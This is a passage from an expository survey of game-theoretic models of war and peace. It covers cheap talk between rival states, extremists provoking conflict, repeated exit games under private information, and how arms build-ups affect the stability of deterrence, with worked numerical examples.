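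Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) has no such contagion, because its states come in two distinct types, those that are greedy and those that seek only security. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if greedy states are rare enough in Kydd's model, security seekers have no reason to arm.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, give a compact version. A normal side gets 1 from peace, g (which is less than 1) from striking a peaceful opponent, 0 if both attack and −l if it alone is struck. A bad side always attacks. Two normal sides can keep the peace as long as neither puts the chance of a bad opponent above

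(1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

With g = 0.5 and l = 2, the limit is 20 per cent. If either side's suspicion exceeds this limit, that side attacks, and the other attacks in self-defence even if it had trusted the first side completely.

The example with a harm of 100 shows why distinct types matter. The 5 per cent of aggressors first frighten sides with costs between 5 and 9.75. If everyone but the aggressors had a cost of at least 10, the fear need not spread.

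Baliga and Sjöström's continuous range seems more realistic, since a taste for prestige or a reluctance to spend can come in any degree. But a continuous range alone doesn't produce contagion, as the case with the squared distribution shows. The prediction depends on how many governments would attack on a 5 or 10 per cent suspicion, which nobody can observe.

### Can the two sides talk their way out?

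Suppose the two sides can exchange messages before they choose whether to attack. The messages are cheap talk, which means they don't directly affect either side's payoff and aren't binding. An obvious plan is for each side to say it wants peace and then keep its word.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this plan in 1990. In his example, mutual peace is worth 9 to each player and mutual attack 7, while a player who attacks a peaceful opponent gets 8 and leaves the victim with 0. A player is better off if the other stays peaceful, whether he plans to stay peaceful himself (9 rather than 0) or to attack (8 rather than 7), so he would promise peace either way. Charness (1998) quotes Aumann's conclusion that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

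Baliga and Sjöström's game has the same difficulty, because every type wants its opponent to hold back. In the simplest honest arrangement, all sides with costs below some level would say "Hawk" and all the others would say "Dove". Baliga and Sjöström show that an arms race would still be certain under this arrangement when the multiplier condition holds. Saying "Hawk" would alarm the opponent, so the toughest types would rather say "Dove".

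They found a less obvious equilibrium that works. It divides the possible types by cost into the normal, the fairly tough and the very tough, who include all the true aggressors. The fairly tough say "Hawk", the normal types sincerely say "Dove", and the very tough lie and say "Dove" too.

| | The other says "Hawk" | The other says "Dove" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Hawk" | Neither attacks | Both attack |
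| Say "Dove" | Both attack | Very tough types attack and normal types do not |

Two players who both say "Hawk" can trust each other, because a true aggressor would have said "Dove". When their messages differ, each attacks because it expects the other to attack.

Suppose again that costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the harm from being struck is 120. The gain from striking a peaceful opponent is 0.94, so just under 1 per cent of types are true aggressors. Without talk, everyone attacks. With talk, under Baliga and Sjöström's equations, types with costs below 15 are very tough, those between 15 and 20 are fairly tough, and those above 20 are normal.

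Very tough types say "Dove" because they want to meet as many peaceful opponents as possible, and an opponent stays peaceful 80 per cent of the time after hearing "Dove" but only 5 per cent of the time after hearing "Hawk". Normal types also say "Dove", because a fight would do them a lot of harm and saying "Hawk" would lead to one 95 per cent of the time.

A fairly tough side cares more about matching what its opponent does. It prefers peace with a peaceful opponent, but it would rather fight than run much risk of being attacked while peaceful. Saying "Hawk" makes a fight likely, but the side then knows from its opponent's message exactly what the opponent will do.

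These motives balance at the boundaries. A side with a cost of 15 expects a payoff of −14.25 whether it says "Hawk" or says "Dove" and attacks. A side with a cost of 20 expects −19 whether it says "Hawk" or says "Dove" and means it.

Talk works here by removing the fairly tough types from the group that says "Dove". After two dovish messages, each side knows that its opponent's cost is either below 15 or above 20. The chance that the opponent is very tough, with a cost below 15, is about 16 per cent, which would frighten any side with a cost below 19.7. But no side that says "Dove" has a cost between 15 and 19.7, so the fear doesn't spread.

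### How rare do aggressors have to be?

Baliga and Sjöström prove that if true aggressors are rare enough, talk can bring the chance of an arms race as close to zero as one likes. In the numerical case, aggressors have to be very rare.

| True aggressors | Very tough | Fairly tough | Normal | Chance that neither side attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 15% | 64% | 43% |
| 0.94% | 15% | 5% | 80% | 64% |
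| 0.18% | 8% | 2% | 90% | 81% |

Above about 8 per cent, the equations have no solution, so this kind of equilibrium disappears. If too many opponents are dangerous, nothing they say can persuade a normal side to take the risk. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a mediator might help then, but leave the question open.

Talk also never exposes the true aggressors, who would not reveal themselves, so in any equilibrium that avoids certain war they sometimes strike peaceful opponents. When 0.94 per cent of sides are true aggressors, a very tough side strikes a trusting one 24 per cent of the time. Every type still gains from talk. For example, a normal side with a cost of 50 can expect to lose 20.5 rather than 50.

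This only partly answers Aumann. His players have known payoffs and all make the same trade-off, while Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium works because different types care to different degrees about knowing what the opponent will do. Even in their model, talk can prevent the war but need not, because this equilibrium is one of several. There is always another in which both sides ignore what they hear, and a further one in which messages carry information but peace prevails only about half the time.

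Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three tactics with arms negotiations. They call Britain a sincere dove in 1912, when it sought a pause in battleship building and Germany took a hawkish line. Hitler was an insincere dove when he signed a naval agreement in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Ronald Reagan talked like a hawk about the Soviet Union and later concluded successful arms control treaties with it. These cases show that governments use all three tactics, but the cases are too few and too loosely matched to the model to test whether governments choose the tactic it predicts for their type.

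Laboratory evidence partly supports Aumann. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that talk moved players towards the better equilibrium in simple coordination games, but that agreements were fragile when each player, whatever he did himself, wanted the other to choose a particular action. This condition always holds in the conflict game.

### When the doubt is about the situation

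Talk is less effective when the two sides are unsure about the same facts. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study two countries that each receive a noisy signal of whether military technology favours offence or defence. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the technology favours offence. Otherwise, it is a stag hunt in which attack is still risk-dominant.

Without talk, both countries always attack, even when their signals strongly indicate a stag hunt. Attack spreads from low signals to higher ones, as in the earlier global game, but here it doesn't stop at a cutoff, because attacking remains risk-dominant however high the signal is.

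Acharya and Ramsay also let the countries talk. If only one country can speak, and it has a limited number of messages to choose from, talk changes nothing. If both can choose between two messages, there are still conditions under which neither ever cooperates. Acharya and Ramsay have no general result for all forms of talk, and they note that their findings do not directly contradict Baliga and Sjöström's. But together the two papers suggest that diplomats have a better chance of calming fears about motives than fears about whether a new weapon rewards the side that strikes first. Baliga and Sjöström also say that talk cannot fix the false alarms in Schelling's model, which come from the warning system.

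Kydd studies how states can reassure each other through actions rather than talk. In his model, states first decide whether to build arms and may later attack. Building gives a rival good reason to be more afraid, so a security seeker can sometimes show its good intentions by not building. Weak states, and states for which arms races and wars are especially expensive, are the most likely to do this. The concession has to be moderately risky. If it had no military value, it would be cheap talk that a greedy state would copy, and if it gave away too much, it would be too dangerous to make.

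### How can an extremist's message start a war?

Public messages can also make matters worse. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an extremist to the conflict game. He belongs to country A and knows how reluctant its leader is to attack. He wants A to attack and would prefer its rival, B, to stay peaceful, and everyone knows this. All he can do is make a public statement or gesture before the two leaders choose. One of the paper's examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada.

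B has reason to listen to the extremist because his behaviour reveals something about A's leader. Provoking B is risky for the extremist, so he does it only if it will change what A does. He keeps quiet if A's leader would attack anyway or would stay peaceful whatever happened. He speaks up only if A's leader would attack when expecting an attack but otherwise stay peaceful. B then infers that A is about to attack and prepares to strike, and A attacks because it expects this. The table gives the cutoffs for costs between 0 and 100, a gain of 5 and a harm of 90.

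| | A attacks if its cost is below | B attacks if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| No extremist | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Extremist provokes | 81.5 | 90.0 |
| Extremist stays quiet | 65.6 | 71.3 |

The extremist's silence is also dangerous, because it rules out many of the leaders who would have kept the peace. He would have spoken up if A's cost had been between 65.6 and 81.5. When he stays silent, B sees a 78 per cent chance that A will attack. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is a clue. In this example, the extremist's presence cuts the chance that both sides stay peaceful from 44 per cent to 5 per cent. Every type of leader on both sides is worse off, even those in A who share his taste for aggression.

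The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorists can succeed only if their targets respond as the terrorists wish, so the targets can always defeat them by refusing to do so. But in this equilibrium, neither side can safely refuse alone, because each expects the other to react. An agreement to stay calm has Aumann's problem, since a leader who planned to attack would also propose one.

There is also an equilibrium in which both sides ignore the extremist, and nothing in the model explains why they would end up in the bad one instead. Baliga and Sjöström answer that leaders may lose office if they look weak, as Jimmy Carter did in 1980 partly because of the Iranian hostage crisis. If B's leader gains enough popularity by reacting to a provocation, the bad equilibrium can become the only one. But with a gain of 5 and a harm of 90, this popularity bonus would have to be worth more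 than 85, almost as much as avoiding a surprise attack.

*The Hobbesian Trap* also describes work with David Lucca on how a hawkish minority can affect a leader. In this work, citizens support a leader only if they think he made the best reply to the other country. In a "limited democracy", the citizens who always favour aggression are numerous enough to keep a leader in power after a needless attack, but those who never favour it are too few to save a leader who failed to respond to an attack. He therefore risks his job only by seeming too soft, and replacing either a dictatorship or a full democracy with such a regime makes conflict more likely.

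### What if fear makes a side back down?

A hawkish extremist has influence only if the actions are complements. If they are substitutes, as in chicken, B's anger makes A less willing to attack, so provoking B would defeat the extremist's purpose.

If we exchange the two payoffs in the example, a side gains 90 by striking a peaceful opponent and loses 5 if it is struck while peaceful. A side certain of a peaceful opponent would attack if attacking cost it less than 90, but in equilibrium fear restrains both sides, and only those with costs below 48.6 attack.

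The person who can influence events is now a pacifist. He holds a "peace rally" when A's leader is tempted to attack but could be scared off. B learns from the rally that A will back down, so B becomes more aggressive, and A backs down. Baliga and Sjöström mention the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which was willing to disarm unilaterally even if that meant giving in to communism.

All types in A lose from the pacifist's presence and all types in B gain. The effect on peace is ambiguous. In the example with the exchanged payoffs, the chance that both sides attack falls from 24 to 10 per cent, but the chance that neither does also falls, from 26 to 18 per cent. (A pacifist has no influence when actions are complements. He would always send whichever message was more calming, so it would carry no information.)

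In real conflicts, people often disagree about whether toughness will provoke an opponent or make it back down. Baliga and Sjöström show that the extremist can still influence the conflict when there is a little doubt about this, but not when there is a lot.

The same doubt can make secrecy safer than openness. *The Hobbesian Trap* includes a model in which a small country may have secret weapons and inspectors can find out whether it does. A fearful great power would attack if it thought the country was probably armed, and a greedy one would attack if it thought the country was probably unarmed. Suppose the greedy power attacks only if the chance of weapons is below 30 per cent, and the fearful power only if it is above 60 per cent. A country that doesn't know which power it faces can avoid attack by running a programme with a 30 per cent chance of success and revealing nothing. Compulsory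 inspections would expose it to attack by the fearful power if it were armed and by the greedy power if it were not.

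## When does peace last if each side may misread the other?

The games in the last two sections end after a single choice. Neighbours who keep the peace today have to choose again tomorrow, and the years of peace ahead give each of them something to lose. The usual case for deterrence depends on this. A surprise attack may pay at once, but it starts a war that costs the attacker more in the long run. Chassang and Padro i Miquel ask whether the argument still works when each side may misread the situation slightly. (Their 2008 working paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010.)

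### A peace that either side can end

In their model, each side receives a payoff π in every period of mutual peace, and the first attack ends the game with the payoffs F, W or S from the first section. Economists call this an exit game. The fighting may continue after the game ends, since F, W and S each sum up everything a side expects from the war.

Both sides value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. A peace that never ends is then worth

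V = π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and π = 1, V is 10, so the payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 0 from the first section fit this model. The last three could arise if each side gets 0.4 a period in war, which makes W = 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a surprise attack gives the attacker 3.4 and its victim −3.6 in the first period. War follows in every later period, so the attacker's discounted total is 7 and the victim's is 0. The one-period payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so only the threat of a lasting war keeps the peace.

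### The test under common knowledge

If π never changes and both sides know it, the test for lasting peace is the one given earlier, that V is at least F for both of them. If V is below F for one side, the best it can hope for by waiting is one more period of peace followed by a successful surprise attack, worth π + δF. That is less than F, because π = (1 − δ)V is less than (1 − δ)F, so it attacks now. If V is at least F, a side that expects its opponent to stay peaceful forever gains nothing by attacking.

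In the example, a surprise attack yields 2.4 more than peace in the first period and 0.6 less in every later one. The later losses have a present value of 5.4, which exceeds the initial gain, so deterrence works. It would work whenever the peace flow is at least (1 − δ)F = 0.7.

### Folding the future into one choice

Chassang and Padro i Miquel then let the peace flow vary. In each period it takes a new value around its usual level π, independent of earlier values. Each side observes this value with its own small error and learns the true value only after choosing whether to attack. They note that it makes little difference if the sides are instead unsure about the gain from a surprise attack. When the errors are small, each side in the most peaceful equilibrium uses a fixed cutoff, staying peaceful if its estimate of the flow is above the cutoff and attacking if it is below.

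Because today's flow does not help predict tomorrow's and the cutoffs never change, reaching the next period in peace is always worth the same amount, U. A side that estimates today's flow at x therefore expects x + δU from mutual peace, and the infinitely repeated game can be analyzed with a single payoff table.

| | The other side stays peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | x + δU | S |
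| Attack | F | W |

Present conditions enter the model through x and future conditions through U. *Strategic risk, civil war and intervention* (Padro i Miquel, 2007), an early workshop paper, had already linked the risk of conflict to both. In it, each side weighs its fear of attack against what it would lose by giving up peace.

The table describes a global game of the kind Carlsson and van Damme solved. If the two sides are alike, a side exactly at the cutoff sees even odds that its opponent's estimate is lower than its own. It is indifferent when x + δU + S = F + W, so the cutoff is

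x = F + W − S − δU.

Peace lasts if the usual flow π lies above this cutoff. Two sides that expect peace to last value the future at U = V, and π + δV is just V again. The condition for peace is therefore

V > F + W − S.

In other words, V − F must be larger than W − S, or equivalently, the tipping point must be above one half.

In the example, lasting peace must be worth more than 11, so the flow must exceed 1.1. A flow of 1 passes the first test but fails the second. The next table compares three flows, assuming both sides expect peace to last.

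| Usual flow π | V | Attacking a peaceful opponent pays below | Cutoff with private estimates | Can peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 1.6 | 5.6 | No |
| 1.0 | 10 | −2.0 | 2.0 | Only under common knowledge |
| 1.2 | 12 | −3.8 | 0.2 | Yes, in both cases |

With a usual flow of 1, a side would attack out of greed only in a period when the flow fell below −2. But as in the one-shot game, the fear of such an attack spreads to higher estimates, until sides attack whenever their estimate is below 2, including in ordinary periods. With a usual flow of 1.2, the fear spreads only to estimates up to 0.2, so ordinary periods stay peaceful.

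Patience helps peace last in both tests, but the two sides need more of it under strategic risk. With the period payoffs above and a flow of 1, peace can last under common knowledge if δ is at least 0.8, while under strategic risk δ has to be above 0.91.

### Two sides with different payoffs

If the sides are not alike, their cutoffs differ by a fraction of the error, and neither side, at its cutoff, sees exactly even odds that the other will attack. If the first side puts that chance at q, the second must put it at 1 − q, because one is the chance that the difference between their errors is less than the gap between their cutoffs, and the other is the chance that it is greater.

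Let a₁ and a₂ be what each side would lose by attacking a peaceful opponent in that period, and b₁ and b₂ what each would lose by staying peaceful against an attack. Both sides are indifferent at their cutoffs when

(1 − q)a₁ = q b₁ and q a₂ = (1 − q)b₂.

Multiplying the two equations removes q and leaves a₁a₂ = b₁b₂. For a peace that both sides expect to last, the general condition is therefore

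(V − F₁)(V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁)(W₂ − S₂),

where V must also be larger than both F₁ and F₂. Chassang and Padro i Miquel explain the product on the right roughly as two fears compounding, since each side's exposure gives the other more reason to fear an attack.

With a flow of 1, the left product in the example is 3 × 3 = 9 and the right product is 4 × 4 = 16, so peace fails. If one side could raise its payoff as a victim from 0 to 2, the right product would fall to 4 × 2 = 8 and peace would last. The other side would be as exposed as before, but it would have less reason to expect an attack.

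### Errors first, then variation

The proof takes two limits in order. First the errors shrink to zero while the flow still varies from period to period, and then the variation shrinks until the flow is nearly always π. The result would fail in the opposite order, because if the flow never varied, both sides would know it without consulting their estimates, and V ≥ F would again be enough for peace. So the second test, like the one-shot result, applies only when private information is precise enough compared with what both sides already know.

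The variation must also include some terrible periods. Suppose the flow were usually 1 and could never fall below −2. Neither side would then attack a reliably peaceful opponent, so nothing would set off the fear of attack, and lasting peace would remain an equilibrium. Chassang and Padro i Miquel avoid this by assuming that the flow can take any value. Anyone who thinks such periods are impossible in a particular conflict, rather than just rare, has a reason to prefer the first test.

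How much the flow varies matters as well, if the second limit is not taken all the way. Let h be the chance that the flow is at or above a cutoff k, and m the average flow in those periods multiplied by h. If both sides use k and their errors are negligible, the future is worth

U = [m + (1 − h)W]/(1 − δh).

Suppose the flow is normally distributed with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table starts with two sides that expect peace to last forever, then shows what happens when they allow for bad periods.

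| Both sides expect attacks when the flow is below | Chance of this in a period | Value of the future, U | Resulting cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never) | 0% | 12.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 62% | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 6.7 | almost 100% | 4.0 | 7.4 |

Peace collapses even though the average flow is above 1.1. A 2 per cent chance of war in each period makes the future less valuable, which raises the cutoff and makes war even more likely. The average would have to be about 1.26 for peace to withstand this much variation. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an average of 1.2 is enough. The cutoff then settles at 0.2, and peace breaks down about once in 30,000 periods.

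If the flow were public, both sides could keep the peace whenever it was above −3.8. Even with the larger standard deviation of 0.5, the flow would almost never fall below that level.

### What does peace gain by passing the test?

Always attacking is an equilibrium in this model however valuable peace is, so the second test applies only to the most peaceful equilibrium. If peace fails the test, even that equilibrium is immediate war, so war is the only equilibrium outcome. If peace passes, lasting peace and immediate war are both equilibria, and the model gives no reason to expect one over the other.

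The one-shot conflict game did have a single outcome at every level of cost, but it included a region where peace was dominant, which this exit game lacks.

Adding a region where conditions are so good that staying is best whatever the partner does would not always restore a single outcome. In *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games*, Chassang (2010) studies a broader class of exit games that includes such a region, and finds that private information narrows the range of equilibria without generally reducing it to one. Several can remain because the payoffs in each period also depend on what the players expect later. With a flow of 1.2, two sides that expect lasting peace value the future at 12, which puts the cutoff at 0.2 and lets the peace last. If they instead expect war in the next period, they value the future at 4, which raises the cutoff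 to 7.4, so they fight now.

To establish this, Chassang needed a stronger version of Carlsson and van Damme's theorem. The original takes the payoffs as given. In an exit game, each possible value of continuing to play produces a different one-shot game, and the errors have to be small enough for all of these games at once. Chassang proves that they can be in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (2007).

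The thesis illustrates the result with two business partners who decide in each period whether to stay or leave. The return from staying varies around an average of 3, and leaving is worth 5 in total. If both partners know the current return, the partnership's value to each can be anywhere from about 5 to about 10, depending on which equilibrium they play. If they have only private estimates of the return, and its standard deviation is 1, there is only one equilibrium, worth about 7.4. With a standard deviation of 0.2, there are two stable equilibria, one near each end of the 5-to-10 range, and an unstable one in between.

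More variation removes the extra equilibria because they depend on self-reinforcing expectations. Chassang (2010) proves in the *Supplement to “Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation”* that there is a single outcome if conditions vary enough. When returns are spread over a wide range, a small shift in the cutoff affects few periods, so it changes the value of the future too little to justify the shift.

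A stable equilibrium can survive a little doubt about what the other side intends to do, and Chassang's method measures how much. Take the peace game with an average flow of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25, where the peaceful cutoff is 0.2. If each side suspects that the other will attack at any flow below 0.5, each responds with a cutoff of 0.36, and further reasoning brings both back to 0.2. If each suspects a cutoff of 0.6, each responds with 0.7, and peace breaks down. This happens whenever the suspected cutoff is above about 0.57. The flow falls below 0.57 in only about six periods in a thousand, so peace can pass the second test and still be vulnerable to a fairly small loss of confidence.

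In the thesis, Chassang finds it reassuring that more than one equilibrium can survive small errors. In many repeated games, players cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on they act as they would in a single encounter. An exit game can represent this arrangement, and refusing to cooperate from the start is always one of its equilibria. If small errors always left exit games with a single equilibrium, they would rule out all cooperation of this kind.

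### Why does a danger that almost never happens matter?

When errors are small, surprise attacks are rare in equilibrium. Chassang's supplement shows that the two players' cutoffs are less than 2σ apart, where σ is the largest possible error. So one side can attack while the other stays peaceful only if the true flow is very close to the cutoffs.

In the stable case, the flow has an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If all errors of up to 0.01 are equally likely, one side launches a surprise attack in about four periods in a million. Most of the rare wars begin with both sides attacking together, after each has correctly seen that conditions are terrible.

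Even so, the payoff from being surprised, S, determines whether there is peace. If S falls from 0 to −2, the condition for lasting peace rises from V > 11 to V > 13, which a flow of 1.2 does not meet. Both sides then attack in nearly every period, even though they still read the flow almost perfectly and surprise attacks are still rare.

This happens because S affects where the cutoff lies, even though few estimates fall near it. As in the one-shot game, a side at the cutoff sees even odds of an attack however accurate its information, so the worse a surprise would be, the better conditions must be before it will risk peace. A side with a somewhat lower estimate is much more confident that its opponent will attack. Chassang calls this effect the "ghost of miscoordination".

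The historical record of successful surprise attacks would therefore be a poor guide to how much fear matters. Two rivals might never have caught each other off guard, yet both might have fought every time because of the losses they would suffer if caught.

### Reputation and wealth

A side might try to avoid war by building a reputation for keeping the peace. In many repeated games, a patient player whose conduct everyone can see gains almost as much from a reputation as from a binding promise. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that this result can fail completely when actions may end the game permanently. The paper identifies conditions under which the patient player can still do as well as if it had committed in advance. It also applies this analysis to repeated global games with exit, which gives a further argument for the risk-dominant outcome.

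Strategic risk can also reverse a prediction about who will cooperate. Chassang's thesis considers two people who can work on a joint project that raises both their incomes as long as neither defects. Suppose the project adds 1 to each person's income in every period. Someone who defects gains 2 in that period instead of 1, and someone whose partner defects loses 5. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that an extra unit matters less to the rich, cooperation requires the following discount factors.

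| Each partner's income | Needed under common knowledge | Needed under strategic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Under common knowledge, the richer pair needs slightly more patience. Cheating offers both pairs the same extra income, but the poorer pair values the project's steady return more relative to that extra income. Under strategic risk, the poorer pair needs more patience, because a partner with an income of 6 who loses 5 is left with almost nothing, which makes it hard to risk relying on anyone. Chassang proves that both patterns hold at every income level for a broad class of preferences, provided that the loss from being let down is at least as large as the gain from cheating.

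## Why can more weapons make war more likely?

More weapons can strengthen deterrence by making war worse for everyone who fights it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found that this happens when payoffs are common knowledge, but not always when each side may misread the other. They consider equal build-ups, in which both sides always have the same stock of weapons, and assume that a larger stock lowers F, W and S.

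Under common knowledge, peace requires only that V be at least F. More weapons lower F, so they always make peace easier to sustain. Under strategic risk, V must exceed F + W − S. More weapons also lower S, which raises this threshold, so they help peace only if the threshold falls overall.

### Three levels of arms

Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 to each side and that the war payoffs depend on how heavily both sides are armed.

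| Weapons | F | W | S | F + W − S | Tipping point | Can peace last under strategic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 56% | Yes |
| More | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 43% | No |
| Extreme destruction | −19.8 | −19.9 | −20 | −19.7 | 99.7% | Yes |

Every payoff falls at each step. F is below 10 at all three levels, so peace could last at each of them under common knowledge, but under strategic risk it breaks down at the middle one. The first step lowers the payoffs from attacking, F and W, by only 0.5, but it lowers S, the payoff from being attacked by surprise, by 2.5. The preemptive incentive, W − S, therefore doubles from 2 to 4. After the second step, war is so destructive that it hardly matters who started it. The preemptive incentive shrinks to 0.1, while a side that attacked a peaceful opponent would lose 29.8.

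In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's formula, more weapons make peace harder to keep only if S, the victim's payoff, falls by more than F and W combined. They describe weapons as destabilizing when S falls more steeply than W and F, but a larger fall than each one separately is not enough. If F and W each fell by 0.5 and S by 0.8, the victim would lose the most, yet F + W − S would fall by 0.2 and peace would be easier to keep.

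Extreme destruction can also leave both sides worse off even though neither would choose to attack. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and war breaks out by accident in one period out of 200, with both sides attacking at once. Peace is then worth about 9.7 to each side with few weapons, but only 8.6 at the level of extreme destruction.

### Where could such payoffs come from?

In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's benchmark model of war, two sides fight over a prize worth m. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons in use. Each side suffers damage D whether or not it wins, and D depends on how many weapons the other side uses.

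Surprise changes how much the weapons count. If both sides have a stock of k, the side that strikes first fights as if it had ρF × k, where ρF is greater than 1. Its victim fights as if it had only ρS × k, where ρS is less than 1 and may be zero. The payoffs are

W = m/2 − D(k)

F = m × ρF/(ρF + ρS) − D(ρS k)

S = m × ρS/(ρF + ρS) − D(ρF k).

The attacker gets the larger share of the prize and suffers only the damage that a weakened victim can inflict. When both stocks grow together, the shares of the prize stay the same, so an equal build-up affects the chances of peace only through the damage. Weapons deter if

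D′(k) + ρS D′(ρS k) > ρF D′(ρF k),

where D′ is the slope of the damage function, or the extra harm done by one more weapon. The left side is the extra harm that a build-up does to a side in a simultaneous war plus the extra harm it does to a surprise attacker. The right side is the extra harm it does to the victim of a surprise attack.

If damage is proportional to the number of weapons, the condition becomes 1 + ρS > ρF. Suppose surprise multiplies the attacker's effective stock by ρF = 1.2 and the victim's by ρS = 0.8. Then 1 + ρS is 1.8, which is more than 1.2, so every addition to the two stocks makes peace easier to keep. If surprise instead doubles the attacker's effective stock and halves the victim's, 1 + ρS is 1.5, which is less than 2, so every addition makes peace harder to keep. If the advantage from surprise is large enough, more weapons are therefore destabilizing however many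 the two sides already have.

### Why are the intermediate weapons the dangerous ones?

Chassang and Padro i Miquel expect damage to rise in an S-shape as the stock of weapons, k, grows. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then hardly at all. A larger k can mean better weapons as well as more of them. They imagine a tribal society moving from traditional weapons to machine guns, where each addition does far more harm than before. They prove that if the damage function is steep enough at some level k*, a build-up is destabilizing when the two stocks are near k*/ρF.

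An extreme case shows why more weapons can make war more likely. Suppose the prize is worth 8, and surprise doubles the attacker's effective stock and halves the victim's. Fewer than 10 effective weapons do almost no damage, while more than 10 do damage of 20. Without damage, F + W − S would be 8.8, so a peace worth 10 could last.

Once both stocks pass 5, a surprise attack has the force of more than 10 weapons and devastates its victim, while a simultaneous war and the victim's retaliation still do almost no damage. S falls by 20, so F + W − S rises to 28.8. When the stocks pass 10, a simultaneous war becomes just as destructive, so W falls by 20 and the sum returns to 8.8. When they pass 20, the victim can devastate the attacker even with its stock halved, so F falls by 20 and the sum drops to −11.2.

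This can also happen when damage rises smoothly with the number of weapons. The next table uses the same prize and effects of surprise, but damage follows D(x) = 20x²/(100 + x²), which rises towards 20 and reaches half that level at 10 weapons.

| Weapons on each side | F | W | S | F + W − S | Can a peace worth 10 last under strategic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.35 | 3.80 | 0.83 | 9.32 | Yes |
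| 5 | 5.22 | 0.00 | −8.40 | 13.62 | No |
| 10 | 2.40 | −6.00 | −14.40 | 10.80 | No |
| 20 | −3.60 | −12.00 | −17.22 | 1.62 | Yes |
| 100 | −12.83 | −15.80 | −18.35 | −10.28 | Yes |

Peace fails when each side has between about 1.6 and 10.8 weapons. Two sides that began with one weapon each and armed at the same rate would have to pass through this range before their weapons protected them. If two sides with 20 weapons each agreed to halve their stocks, they would move back into the range, so equal cuts can be as dangerous as equal increases.

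A larger first-strike advantage usually makes a build-up more destabilizing. Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove this for the range where each additional weapon adds more damage than the last. Where damage is levelling off, a larger advantage can make a build-up less destabilizing, because a surprise attack already does nearly as much damage as it can and further weapons add little.

### Why do very large stocks help?

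Very large stocks help because damage has a ceiling. Once both sides have hundreds of weapons, a simultaneous war is almost as bad as a surprise attack, so further weapons no longer add to the incentive to preempt. But the damage from retaliation is by then also close to 20, which makes attacking a peaceful opponent a disaster.

Without a ceiling on damage, there might be no such recovery. If damage stayed proportional to the number of weapons, and surprise doubled one stock and halved the other, F + W − S would rise as long as the build-up continued. Chassang and Padro i Miquel defend the ceiling by pointing out that in a complete nuclear holocaust, the number of bombs used would make no difference to anyone's payoff. That seems reasonable for nuclear war, but the two sides must be able to build enough weapons to reach the ceiling. If more weapons would always do more harm, F + W − S is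 still rising.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that peace is at least as easy to keep with very large stocks as with any smaller ones, but they do not prove that it will last. If the prize is worth 8 and peace is worth 5, peace passes the test at very large stocks only if the maximum damage is above 3.8. Even then, war is still an equilibrium.

### What if the first strike disarms the victim?

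To illustrate their claim about large stocks, Chassang and Padro i Miquel imagine that F, W and S all approach the same terrible value, so attacking first gains nothing. This requires that the victim can retaliate. But their benchmark allows ρS to be zero, in which case a surprise attack destroys or disables all of the victim's weapons.

In that case, the attacker wins the whole prize and suffers no damage, so with a prize of 8, F is 8 however many weapons there are. F + W − S is 12 when there are almost no weapons, rises to about 18.7 when each side has 7, and falls back towards 12 as the stocks become very large. A peace worth 10 therefore fails at every level of weapons. A very large stock still does at least as well as any smaller one, but no better than almost no weapons.

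A disarming strike also weakens the result for common knowledge. Chassang and Padro i Miquel say that their benchmark satisfies the assumption that F falls as both sides arm, but F does not change when ρS is zero. A peace worth 10 still passes the common-knowledge test because F is only 8, but more weapons do not make it more secure. Even the simple argument for deterrence depends on some of the victim's weapons surviving.

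Whether peace can last depends heavily on the share of weapons that survives a surprise attack. If surprise cuts the victim's effective stock to 5 per cent rather than 50 per cent, a peace worth 10 can last only when each side has at least about 66 weapons, up from about 11. This assumes that the surviving share stays the same as stocks grow. If a build-up also brings more accurate missiles, that share may shrink, and a side could acquire many more weapons without being able to retaliate any harder.

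The stabilizing effect therefore comes from weapons that can survive an attack, not from destructive power alone. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) make the same point in *Arms Races and Conflict* about mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck. In their account, the superpowers reached this position by putting long-range missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not reliably find and destroy. In the benchmark model, moving missiles from fixed sites to submarines would raise ρS and leave k unchanged, so two arsenals of the same size can have opposite effects on peace.

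### What if the two sides choose their weapons?

Chassang and Padró i Miquel ask what happens to peace when both sides have more weapons, but they take the stocks as given and don't explain why the sides would acquire them. They name this as an obvious subject for further research. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008), their follow-up later that year, still leaves the question open.

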